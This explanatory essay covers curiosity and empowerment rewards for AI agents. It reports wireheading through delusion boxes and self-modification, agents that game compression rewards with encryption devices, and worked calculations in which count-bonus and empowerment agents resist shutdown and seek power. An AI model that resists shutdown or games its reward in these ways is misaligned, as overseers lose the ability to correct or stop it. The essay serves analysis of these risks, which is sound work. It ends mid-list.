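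The knowledge-seeking agent acts to make ρ(h) as low as possible, where h is the history and ρ(h) is the total weight of the environments that fit it. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely environments. Before the agent has seen anything, ρ(h) is 1. An observation that rules out eight of them lowers it to 1/2, and another that rules out four more lowers it to 1/4.

The box can't help the agent lower ρ(h) any further. If the agent programs the box to show a red square and then sees one, it can't rule out any environment that contains such a box, because they would all have produced the same observation. To lower ρ(h), the agent has to look at the world behind the box.

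Let P be the probability the reward-seeking agent gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r̄), so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at a lower P. If it normally expects half the maximum reward, being more than two-thirds sure is enough.

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2017) built simplified versions of these agents that run on small grids. One demonstration resembles the delusion box. A reward-seeking agent was looking for a tile that dispenses reward. When a tile that would let it modify itself came within its six-step planning horizon, the agent gave up the search and went straight to that tile. After that, every observation carried the maximum reward and the agent did nothing useful.

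Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite their code. For comparison, they added a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In the case they examine, the only possible change turns an agent into a simpleton that receives no reward. An ideal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it collects the full reward as long as its code is unchanged. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before it uses the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

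The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to notice threats, but it makes wrong predictions when it does. It could avoid these errors by showing itself a predictable sequence instead, but then it couldn't see danger coming.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs that code to keep choosing informative actions. But intact code has no value to the agent unless it also keeps learning, so it doesn't become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

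That conclusion goes further than their arguments. They present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to end up behaving the same way. They also judge an agent by whether it does what its utility function was meant to make it do. An agent could pass that test by studying the real world without deceiving itself, and still do great harm to whatever it studies.

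### Noise and traps

The utility −ρ(h) works only if the environment contains no randomness. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so, as in the noisy-TV problem, an agent can bring ρ(h) close to its minimum by watching the coin while learning nothing.

Orseau and colleagues fixed this in 2013 with a version for random environments. Its utility is information gain about which environment it is in, so it gets no reward from flips of a coin whose odds it knows. Aslanides put a tile that produces random observations into one of the grids. Agents that sought improbable observations got stuck on the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-gain agent explored normally. In another grid without such a tile, the information-gain agent was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every reachable square, because it learned a little more from each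 visit about how likely that square was to dispense reward.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the twelve-room maze, an agent that falls into the pit has nothing more to learn there and loses everything it could have learned elsewhere. It avoids the pit only while that loss matters. If it has one press left and the door to the pit is the only thing it hasn't tried, opening that door is the most informative thing it can do. An agent that doesn't yet suspect a trap can also walk into it.

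The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, but only those it could still take from its current state. Viteri and colleagues point out that, after an agent has chosen to receive three of the four bits, no later action would reveal the fourth. The agent can then predict the outcome of everything it is still able to do without knowing the fourth bit, which it could once have learned.

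### Compression progress and the encryption machine

Schmidhuber presented compression progress, his reward for finding a shorter way to store everything observed so far, at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (covered live by The New Atlantis, 2009). He said science and art are both about finding the essence of things and so compressing them further, as when a caricaturist captures a famous face in a few lines. The idea is appealing because one short formula seems to account for much of what people admire in curious minds, and seems to avoid rewarding an agent for staying in a dark room or watching a screen of static.

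Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected from the audience. By his account in a 2016 talk at Stanford, Schmidhuber offered compression progress as the one goal anyone needs to give an AI. Yudkowsky answered that science does help an agent compress its observations, but that the agent would achieve far more compression progress by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

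Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a secret 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like a million coin flips, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device shows the key, a short program can regenerate the whole stream, so the agent needs perhaps a thousand bits. The agent has earned about 999,000 bits of reward, a thousand times as much as it would get for working out that a lamp alternates between red and green. The device then repeats the process with a new key.

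MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the Stanford talk, explains the general pattern with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. If the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, a crude goal leads to the right result. If it has more options, the highest-scoring one may be something the designer never considered, such as pouring in bucket after bucket to become slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. Similarly, art and science are good ways for an agent to make compression progress if it can't build encryption devices.

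The best defence of Schmidhuber's idea concerns how the agent measures what it stores. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* analyses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A random-number program turns a secret seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. In the objection, the agent stores the sequence and then obtains the seed, which shortens its record from about 2ⁿ bits to about n. Looks shows that the agent gains nothing from this if it counts only the length of its programs, not their running time. Without the seed, it can still store a short program that tries every possible seed until the output matches the beginning of the sequence. That takes about n bits, so obtaining the seed doesn't shorten the record. If the agent also counts about one extra bit for each doubling of the running time, the gain is only about the logarithm of n.

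But as Looks notes, Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power. They can't try every seed or key, so the objection applies to any agent that someone could build. Looks suggests weighting data by kind, with no weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for books or human faces. One could also measure progress on a fixed set of test data. The total reward would then equal the improvement from start to finish, and an agent couldn't increase it by adding encrypted streams to its own history. Both approaches require someone to decide which data matter, which a single universal principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

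Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power. In an example by Viteri and colleagues, one of two buttons reveals an unknown fact about the world, and the other produces a random bit. After the agent's first press, it sees that button's result repeated forever. Even a perfect compressor can't tell the fact from the random bit without knowing which button is which. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such compressor, the buttons can be wired so that pressing only the random one at the start is among the best policies. The result doesn't cover a compressor that knows the wiring.

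Schmidhuber still works on the idea, but for a narrower use. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) treat interestingness as a way to predict which tasks or data will lead to further progress. They consider this prediction one of the bottlenecks to building AI systems that improve themselves. An agent can use such a rule to decide what to study next without making compression its final goal.

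### Would a curious AI keep people around?

In July 2023, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan for his new company, xAI. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him at length. Musk wants an AI that is as curious and truth-seeking as possible and tries to understand the universe. He expects it to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He prefers this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also worries that an AI with a precise idea of good behaviour could easily flip to the opposite.

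The results on knowledge-seeking agents provide a stronger version of this argument than Musk gave. People and their societies are among the most complicated things an AI could study, and nobody can bring them back once they are gone. For an agent that maximises information gain, wiping them out would be a little like falling into the pit, because it could no longer learn anything new from them.

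In August 2026, Musk gave his latest reason why his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026) reported it in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* and was openly baffled by it.

Alexander likes the spirit of Musk's plan and shares his unease about building one group's values into an AI. His first objection is that an AI's interest in people would not protect them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also decide that the efficient way to study people is to scan and simulate them, and then have no need for the living people.

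A curious agent would also lose interest in people as it learned about them. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to other experiments. The mathematics of information gain supports Alexander here. An agent can't expect to learn more bits about people than it was initially uncertain about, and each bit it learns leaves fewer to learn. Learning everything about people might take a very long time, but throughout that time the AI would have to compare studying them with whatever else it could do with the same planet. The argument about the pit shows that a curious agent would lose something by destroying people, but not that it would lose more than it could learn by using their land, energy and matter for something else.

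Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and the AI goes on to discover Mayan cities in the jungle and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to value knowing where every atom in the solar system is. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal by emptying the solar system, because no atoms would be left to locate. Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agent had the same problem on a small scale, since its training rewards did not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Alexander also argues that curiosity offers no protection from the flipping Musk worries about, because an AI that flipped from curious to incurious would prefer dull moon rocks to people.

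He also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a maximum that people would find very boring. The ideal agents above are good evidence for this. The count bonus and surprise are highest in front of a display from which the agent can learn nothing, and compression progress is highest next to an encryption machine. Information gain does better, though it gives an agent with unlimited time no reason either to inspect the alarm or to avoid it.

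Alexander's last point is that people can change course if they build an AI that follows orders. They can order it to be curious and tell it to stop when it starts dissecting someone. If they make curiosity its final goal, they can't undo that choice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a curiosity drive is useful, and probably essential early in training, when an agent can't yet work out what is worth knowing. But he thinks it makes an AI more capable and less safe. He doesn't want an AI that finds him in a burning house and feels torn between rescuing him and finding out how people behave when they are on fire.

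Byrnes's alternative is an AI that seeks information only as a means to its other goals. People do this when they read a boring book because it will help them with something they care about, even though they are more curious about almost anything else. Once an AI understands that considering every option makes a rescue more likely to succeed, it will consider them without any reward for doing so. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which learned to protect its queen in chess without a separate reward for keeping it, because losing the queen usually means losing the game.

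One reply to Byrnes is that situations change, and an AI without curiosity might never notice the fire hose around the corner. He answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognise this risk as well as people do, and so would look around. If he is right, designers could switch off the curiosity reward late in training without making the AI less capable, but only once the AI is good at judging what it needs to find out.

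## Does rewarding novelty or knowledge make survival and open options useful?

An agent discovers nothing after someone switches it off, so survival could become useful to a curious agent, as the queen is useful to AlphaZero for winning. Rewarding only novelty or knowledge may therefore give the agent a reason to stay on and keep its options open.

### Fifty moves on a four-pixel screen

A thought experiment by Alexander Turner, who led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, shows how much the usefulness of survival and open options depends on what a goal ranks. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 2 × 2 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later moves don't change what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control to the end.

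If the agent starts with pixel 2, it then has 49 free choices among four pixels. Each set of choices produces a different sequence of images, so 4⁴⁹ (about 3.2 × 10²⁹) sequences are possible. If it starts with pixel 1, only one sequence of images is possible.

If a goal gives each film a different value and those values are shuffled among the films, the film that follows death gets the highest value in only about one shuffle in 3.2 × 10²⁹, because it is one of 4⁴⁹ + 1 films. In every other shuffle, the agent does better to start with pixel 2. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, the figure is one in 10¹⁹⁶. Losing only some control has a similar effect. An opening move that restricts the agent to two of the 10,000 pixels leaves 2⁴⁹ films, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, a minute share of the total.

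As with button presses in the pit, this advantage disappears if the goal ranks actions as well as images, because a dead agent can still make 4⁴⁹ different sequences of moves. Any shuffle that favours one opening can be turned into one that favours the other by swapping the values assigned to the two openings' sequences. Turner expects the best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind to look like "random twitching".

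Rewards for states lie in between. Suppose the agent stays in its final state forever, so only that state matters in the long run. Turner counts 16 final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, so 16/17 of the shuffles favour survival. But every move flips one pixel, so after 50 moves the number of black pixels has changed by an even number. Only 8 of the 16 images are therefore possible, and the correct share is 8/9.

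| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Shuffles that favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 50% |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Observation histories | 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | All but one in 3.2 × 10²⁹ |

The Beal effect in computer chess is a practical example. A program that assigns random values to positions still tends to beat a copy of itself that looks fewer moves ahead. A branch with many positions is most likely to contain the highest random value, so the program steers towards positions where it has many legal moves.

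Turner still considers the mathematics correct, but now thinks it has no practical relevance to AI alignment, because trained agents are not optimal and a reward function is not a goal. Later work by Turner and Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimality. They find that agents can tend to seek power as long as their decision-making is retargetable, meaning roughly that the same process could be directed at many different goals.

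### A curiosity reward is not a random draw

An ideal agent that maximises information gain avoids the pit while it still has more to learn elsewhere, so applying the table directly to curiosity can mislead. The table implies that information gain, prediction error and learning progress should be neutral towards survival, because they rank action-observation histories. It also implies that count bonuses and random network distillation should strongly favour survival, because they rank observation histories.

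The theorem describes what is typical of goals on a given domain, but a curiosity reward is one particular goal. A random goal over action-observation histories might assign a high value to a sequence of useless presses in the dark, whereas information gain never does, because those presses teach the agent nothing. To find out whether a curiosity reward favours survival, we have to calculate the values it assigns.

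Take a count bonus that pays 1/√k on the k-th visit to a state. The agent has 100 steps, all counts start at zero, and it can move freely between the available states. If it stays in one state, its total is

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√100 ≈ 18.6

If the agent divides its steps evenly among 25 states, it visits each one four times. The rewards from each state add up to 1 + 0.707 + 0.577 + 0.5 = 2.784, so the total for all 25 states is 69.6.

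| Number of states, all visited equally often | Total bonus over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 50.2 |
| 25 | 69.6 |
| 100 | 100 |

Access to more states therefore directly increases the total bonus. Over long periods the total is roughly 2√(mT), where m is the number of states and T is the number of steps, so quadrupling the number of states roughly doubles the bonus.

If someone switches the agent off after it has spent 20 steps visiting 20 new states, it has earned 20 in bonuses and loses the other 49.6. If it could prevent the shutdown by spending five steps that earn no bonus, its total would be 67.1 instead of 20. An ideal agent with no other reward would therefore prevent the shutdown.

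The result changes if the program keeps counting after the shutdown and treats the dark screen as another state. The 80 dark steps then add 16.5, for a total of 36.5. An early shutdown still leaves the agent worse off, but the best plan now includes a late one. In that plan, the agent spends about as many steps in the dark as in each of the other 25 states, and leaves the dark until last because it can't come back. Spending the last four steps there raises the total from 69.6 to 70.4, so survival is useful to this agent only while it has better states to visit.

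### How the incentive fades

An agent has less reward to lose from shutdown as its surroundings become familiar. The table shows the reward an agent expects over the next 100 steps in an environment with 25 states, among which it has divided its time evenly so far. It would lose this reward if someone switched it off and the rewards stopped. In the third column, each state reveals one unknown bit on the first visit. In the fourth, each state contains a coin of unknown bias, which the agent flips once per visit. The columns use different units, so they are useful only for comparing how fast the rewards fall.

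| Steps already taken | Count bonus | Information gain, one hidden bit per state | Information gain, one coin per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6 | 25 bits | 18.8 bits |
| 100 | 39.7 | 0 | 8.8 bits |
| 2,500 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.7 bits |
| 250,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.007 bits |

With hidden bits, the agent has learned everything after one tour and then has no reason to prefer being on to being off. With coins, it can always learn more, but it does so more and more slowly. It expects about 2.7 bits from the first 100 flips of a coin and only half a bit from the next 100. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy can gain only a finite amount of information in total.

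A shrinking curiosity reward doesn't by itself make an agent accept shutdown. An ideal agent with no other reward prefers 0.007 bits to nothing, so it will still resist if there is no penalty for doing so. The shrinkage matters when another reward competes with curiosity. Suppose the count bonus has a weight of 0.1 and the agent earns a task reward of 1 for letting someone switch it off. The agent resists at the start, when it would lose 6.96 in bonuses by shutting down, but complies after 2,500 steps, when it would lose only 0.99.

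Some curiosity rewards don't fade. If the counts restart in every episode, the full 69.6 is at stake each time, however long training lasts. A reward for surprise also doesn't fade if the agent can keep flipping a fair coin.

Discounting limits how far ahead the incentive reaches. In an endless corridor where every step leads to a new room and gives a reward of 1, the total discounted reward is 10 when γ = 0.9, and a shutdown 50 steps from now reduces it by only 0.05. When γ = 0.99, the total is 100 and the same shutdown reduces it by 60.5, so the agent would give up far more immediate reward to prevent it.

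In the corridor, the incentive persists because the next 100 rooms are worth as much after a million steps as they were at the start. The incentive can even grow if the agent becomes better at learning. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and learns 1 bit per step. If it spends the first 100 steps building an instrument that doubles its rate of learning, it learns 1,800 bits instead of 1,000. It would then lose 1,000 bits if it were shut down halfway through, instead of 500. Materials and equipment become useful in a world like this, along with survival. If there were only 200 bits to learn, an agent that doesn't discount would gain nothing from the instrument, because it could learn all 200 bits without it.

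### Exploring until something fatal happens

Exploration can also destroy the agent. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and study asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from their current position in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This guarantee is weak because an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no agent could do better from there.

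Even so, they prove that the guarantee is dangerous. For the stronger version of asymptotic optimality, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some minimum probability. Let the event be the agent's own destruction. The agent is then either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally could destroy itself. The argument has four steps:

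1. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to carry out some plan, but stops trying it after a certain number of attempts.
2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but would pay the maximum reward forever after one more attempt.
3. In that environment the agent would miss out forever, which breaks the guarantee. It must therefore try every plan again and again without end.
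4. If one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero.

With ε = 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule it out, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to test such possibilities.

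These agents seek task reward and use curiosity only to explore. Two of the three main designs with the guarantee explore in bursts that maximise information gain. The bursts become rarer as the agents learn, but the result still applies to these designs. A pure knowledge-seeker, by contrast, weighs the risk and avoids traps it suspects.

AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, also weighs the reward it could lose by exploring and may stop exploring altogether. In a simplified example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 0 or 1. There is a 25% chance that the second button gives 1 from the start, a 25% chance that it starts to at some unknown later time, and a 50% chance that it never does. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that earning 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second button once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent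 tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops taking the risk, though it may miss a better reward forever.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more information it expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Relying on the mentor helps only if the mentor avoids fatal mistakes. Information gain determines when Mentee asks for help, so it never rewards the agent for taking a risk on its own.

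### Open options are not the same as survival

Philosophers have questioned whether the theorems support the broader claims people draw from them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its current desires, and actions that lead to more choices later, but finds no general tendency towards survival, gathering resources or improving its own intelligence.

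The preference for later choices comes from the same arithmetic as the pixel example. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, each offered on a different day. It has a one in ten chance of liking today's prize best, so it waits nine times out of ten. Gallow then replaces the prizes with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play with a 1-in-6 chance of dying and face the same choice again if it survives. Most plans begin by playing. If Sia chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it will probably play, so a tendency to keep options open can lead it to risk its life.

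The two tendencies can also conflict. Replying to comments on a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow noted that plans with more choices are more numerous but less predictable, and could not say in general which effect is stronger.

The count bonus from earlier gives a curious agent a similar reason to gamble. Suppose the agent can either stay in one state for 100 steps and earn 18.6, or go through a door that has a 1-in-6 chance of destroying it and otherwise leads to 25 new states. Going through earns 69.6 if the agent survives, so the expected reward is 5/6 × 69.6 = 58.0 and an ideal agent goes through. It would accept any risk of destruction up to about 73%. The bonus makes survival useful because the agent must survive to reach new states, but the agent will still take a considerable risk of destruction to reach them.

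Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including partly random ones. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a situation that offers everything another does and more. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so survival normally gives it at least as much power. Free information can likewise add to its power but not reduce it, because the agent can always ignore the information. Knowledge is therefore a means to other goals for most agents, but for an agent rewarded for information gain, knowledge is the end and survival is one of the means.

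Tarsney also proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees success instead of giving it an 11/12 chance. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. We can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

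Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems include almost nothing about how designers choose a reward, and that a result about what would happen if nobody exercised any judgement doesn't tell us what real designers will produce. This objection has less force for a curiosity reward, because we know something about what the designers are rewarding. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that shuffled versions of an agent's values reveal little about its behaviour, because the agent acts on its own values. Both objections weaken the general argument, but neither affects the calculation for the count bonus, which uses the actual reward.

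Thorstad also shows that counting options can lead to a strange conclusion. The example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so telling an AI about Dreamland would make it safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

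For an agent with a count bonus, the strange conclusion is correct. If Dreamland has 100 states that the program counts separately, the agent earns 100 there in 100 steps, compared with 69.6 in the 25-state world outside. An agent rewarded for information gain would stay out if it already knew how Dreamland worked and still had something to learn outside. The effect of a novelty reward therefore depends heavily on whether similar states count as different, and a designer could use this to make shutdown attractive.

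Thorstad's main criticism is that showing survival or power would be useful to an agent falls well short of showing that the agent would take control away from humanity to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. The same applies to curiosity rewards. An ideal count-maximiser has a reason to prevent its shutdown, but how much harm it would do depends on what else it values, how much novelty remains, and whether people obstruct it. Tarsney points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. An agent exploring an empty corridor takes nothing from anyone, but it has a reason to act against people if they plan to switch it off or if they control access to places it hasn't explored.

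## Does an empowerment reward build in power-seeking on purpose?

A novelty bonus makes open options useful because the agent needs them to reach states it hasn't seen. An empowerment reward directly rewards the agent for having options, whether or not it ever uses them. The designers have therefore chosen option-seeking as the goal, so we can predict it without a theorem about instrumental convergence.

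The two kinds of agent often act alike, but in an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Alexander Turner gave an example where they differ. An agent can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and it could use a step to upgrade its teleporter to reach that place too. Suppose there are ten places in all, and the agent wants to be in one of them, picked at random. Nine times out of ten it goes straight there and skips the upgrade. An agent rewarded for empowerment always upgrades, because it has no particular destination and the upgrade raises its score from log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits to log₂ 10 = 3.32.

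An empowerment reward also gives the agent a lasting reason to stay on. In the 25-state environment where the count bonus faded, an agent that can reach every state within its horizon earns log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits at every step, and nothing once someone switches it off. A shutdown therefore deprives it of 464 bits over the next 100 steps, whether it happens at the start or after 250,000 steps. After 250,000 steps, a shutdown would take away almost no count bonus.

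Even so, the agent doesn't always put its own survival first. When it is shut in an area of four states, where it earns only 2 bits per step, it would accept up to a 57% chance of destruction to go through a door that leads to the 25 states.

### What the designers wanted

Klyubin and colleagues started from a problem in biology that resembles sparse reward. A single mistake can kill an animal, and evolution has only a limited population to learn from, so death alone seems too crude a signal. Their central hypothesis was that an individual can use some general-purpose measure to judge how well placed it is long before it dies or reproduces. They based this measure on control, and they recommend "actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control" for someone who doesn't know what to do.

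So the designers did mean to reward control. But they sum up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", which puts other goals first. If two routes to the exit are equally short, an agent that uses empowerment as a tie-breaker takes the one with more side doors. When empowerment is the only reward, the agent has no other goal to put first, so it has no reason to go to the exit.

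Their 2005 experiments mapped empowerment across grids and used it to evolve sensors and sets of moves, but did not test an agent of that kind. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) likewise suggests that empowerment could identify the direction in which evolution adapts an organism's senses and movements. In this account, control matters because it helps organisms survive and reproduce. An organism that evolved to seek control might still pursue it for its own sake, much as the chest-opening agent described earlier kept collecting keys it couldn't use. That agent learned to seek keys by accident, whereas designers who use an empowerment reward train an agent to seek control on purpose.

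### Empowerment and POWER

Turner and his co-authors came to a similar idea from the opposite direction. They wanted to measure how useful a state would be to an agent whose goal we don't know. Their measure, POWER, averages over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the return the best policy for R earns from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. The formula for empowerment, max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S′), contains no rewards.

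A small example shows how the two can differ. Each room has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The agent makes one choice at its starting point and can't undo it.

| What the agent can do | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the pit | 0 | 0.50 |
| Enter either of two rooms and stay there | 1 | 0.67 |
| Enter any of three one-way loops of 100 rooms | 1.58 | 0.56 |

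The three loops have the most empowerment at every horizon, because after any number of steps the agent could be in one of three different rooms. They have less POWER than the two rooms because every loop mixes good rooms with bad ones, so it hardly matters which loop the agent picks. With two rooms, it can spend all its time in the better one. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore takes the loops, even though the two rooms are the better choice on average for an agent that wants options as a means to a goal.

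*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes two criticisms of empowerment. First, the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and empowerment doesn't always converge as the horizon grows. If an agent starts in a hub with two side rooms that lead only back to it, it can be in either side room after an odd number of steps but only in the hub after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0. Second, empowerment ignores what happens on the way. In another example, an agent chooses between two rooms, then moves to one of two final rooms and stays there. Its POWER is 0.65 if the first choice determines the final room and 0.67 if it can make both choices freely, but its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. Turner and his co-authors suggest that measuring the capacity from actions to whole paths, as the version based on directed information does, might fix this.

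POWER also depends on the designer's choice of discount rate and distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in that distribution rewards only being in the pit, the pit has the highest POWER. POWER's advantage here is that it measures options by how useful they are for obtaining reward.

That link makes it possible to say exactly when an agent with a goal should act as if options were all it cared about. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent that learns its goal only at some later time t. Its expected score has two parts:

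score = average reward collected on the way + γ^(t+1) × POWER of the state it is in at time t

If every state is equally rewarding on average, the first part is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy before the goal arrives is the one that maximises discounted POWER. Until then, an observer could easily mistake this agent for one that values power for its own sake. Once the goal arrives, the agent gives up whatever options the goal doesn't require.

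An agent that already has a goal may not gather options even at first. In one small environment that Turner and his co-authors analyse, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with a POWER of 0.67. The action with the higher-POWER result is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

A weakness of both measures is that they credit the agent with everything its best possible choices could achieve. By that standard, anyone can win the lottery, because one possible policy is to buy the winning ticket. Turner's remedy is to use the best policy the agent knows. If the agent could end up in five places but knows how to reach only three, its POWER without discounting is 0.75 instead of 0.83. On this version, knowledge is a means to power, because learning how to reach the other two places would increase the agent's POWER.

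### Holding options without using them

Suppose an agent has a ticket good for any one of eight trips. While it holds the ticket, it can bring about any of eight outcomes, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. Taking a trip uses up the ticket and removes those 3 bits. If the agent is rewarded each day for its empowerment, it earns 300 bits by keeping the ticket for 100 days and almost nothing by leaving on the first day. The reward therefore favors keeping the ticket, whereas an agent that wanted to visit one of the destinations would leave on the first day.

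The same preference can make an agent interfere with things unrelated to its task. In the AXRP interview, Turner describes an agent beside a conveyor belt carrying sushi that will fall off the end. The agent gets no reward whatever happens to the sushi. Turner thinks that an agent set to maximise its power, or even just to maintain it, would stop the sushi from falling, because losing the sushi would leave it with fewer options later.

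What the agent collects depends on how its options combine. To gain one bit of empowerment, it has to double the number of rooms within reach or add just one two-way switch, provided it has enough actions to set every switch. The options needn't be useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light that only it sees, where empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash.

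Empowerment also has a ceiling, which can remove the incentive to seek power. An agent's actions can't carry more information than the action sequence contains. In the twelve-room maze, ten presses of four buttons contain 20 bits, while the rooms alone give the agent at most 3.58. If the agent can also see a screen that logs every press, every room scores the full 20 bits, including the pit, where the buttons no longer move anything but the screen still logs them. The agent then has no reason to avoid the pit, as with goals over action-observation histories. It would also gain nothing by controlling anything besides the screen, though it would still need the screen to keep working.

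The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) describes a weaker version of this problem. A command that repeats whatever the agent types, or a mirror in a 3D world, gives the agent a lot of control over what it senses but very little over anything else. Cannell proposes measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its sensors. This helps in some cases, but the state of the world also includes the log on the screen. Whether an empowerment reward produces power-seeking in the ordinary sense therefore depends on what the designer counts as an outcome.

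### Does an ideal learner end up maximising empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an ideal reward-seeker seeks power both as a means to reward and as a direct consequence of maximising empowerment. This is close to saying that any sufficiently good agent ends up maximising empowerment, in which case the designer's choice of reward would matter much less.

Their argument concerns AIXI, the ideal planner described earlier, and Self-AIXI, a version from 2023 that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. The argument uses the decoder bound described earlier:

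variational empowerment = I − D

Here I is the mutual information, and D is the gap between the true probabilities of the actions and the decoder's guesses. There are four steps:

1. Let π* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective for the divergence between π* and ζ. The original version has no such penalty.
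2. In the formula for the bound, they put π* in place of the true probabilities and ζ in place of the decoder's guesses. D is now the divergence between the two policies.
3. Earlier work proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. They infer that D shrinks to zero.
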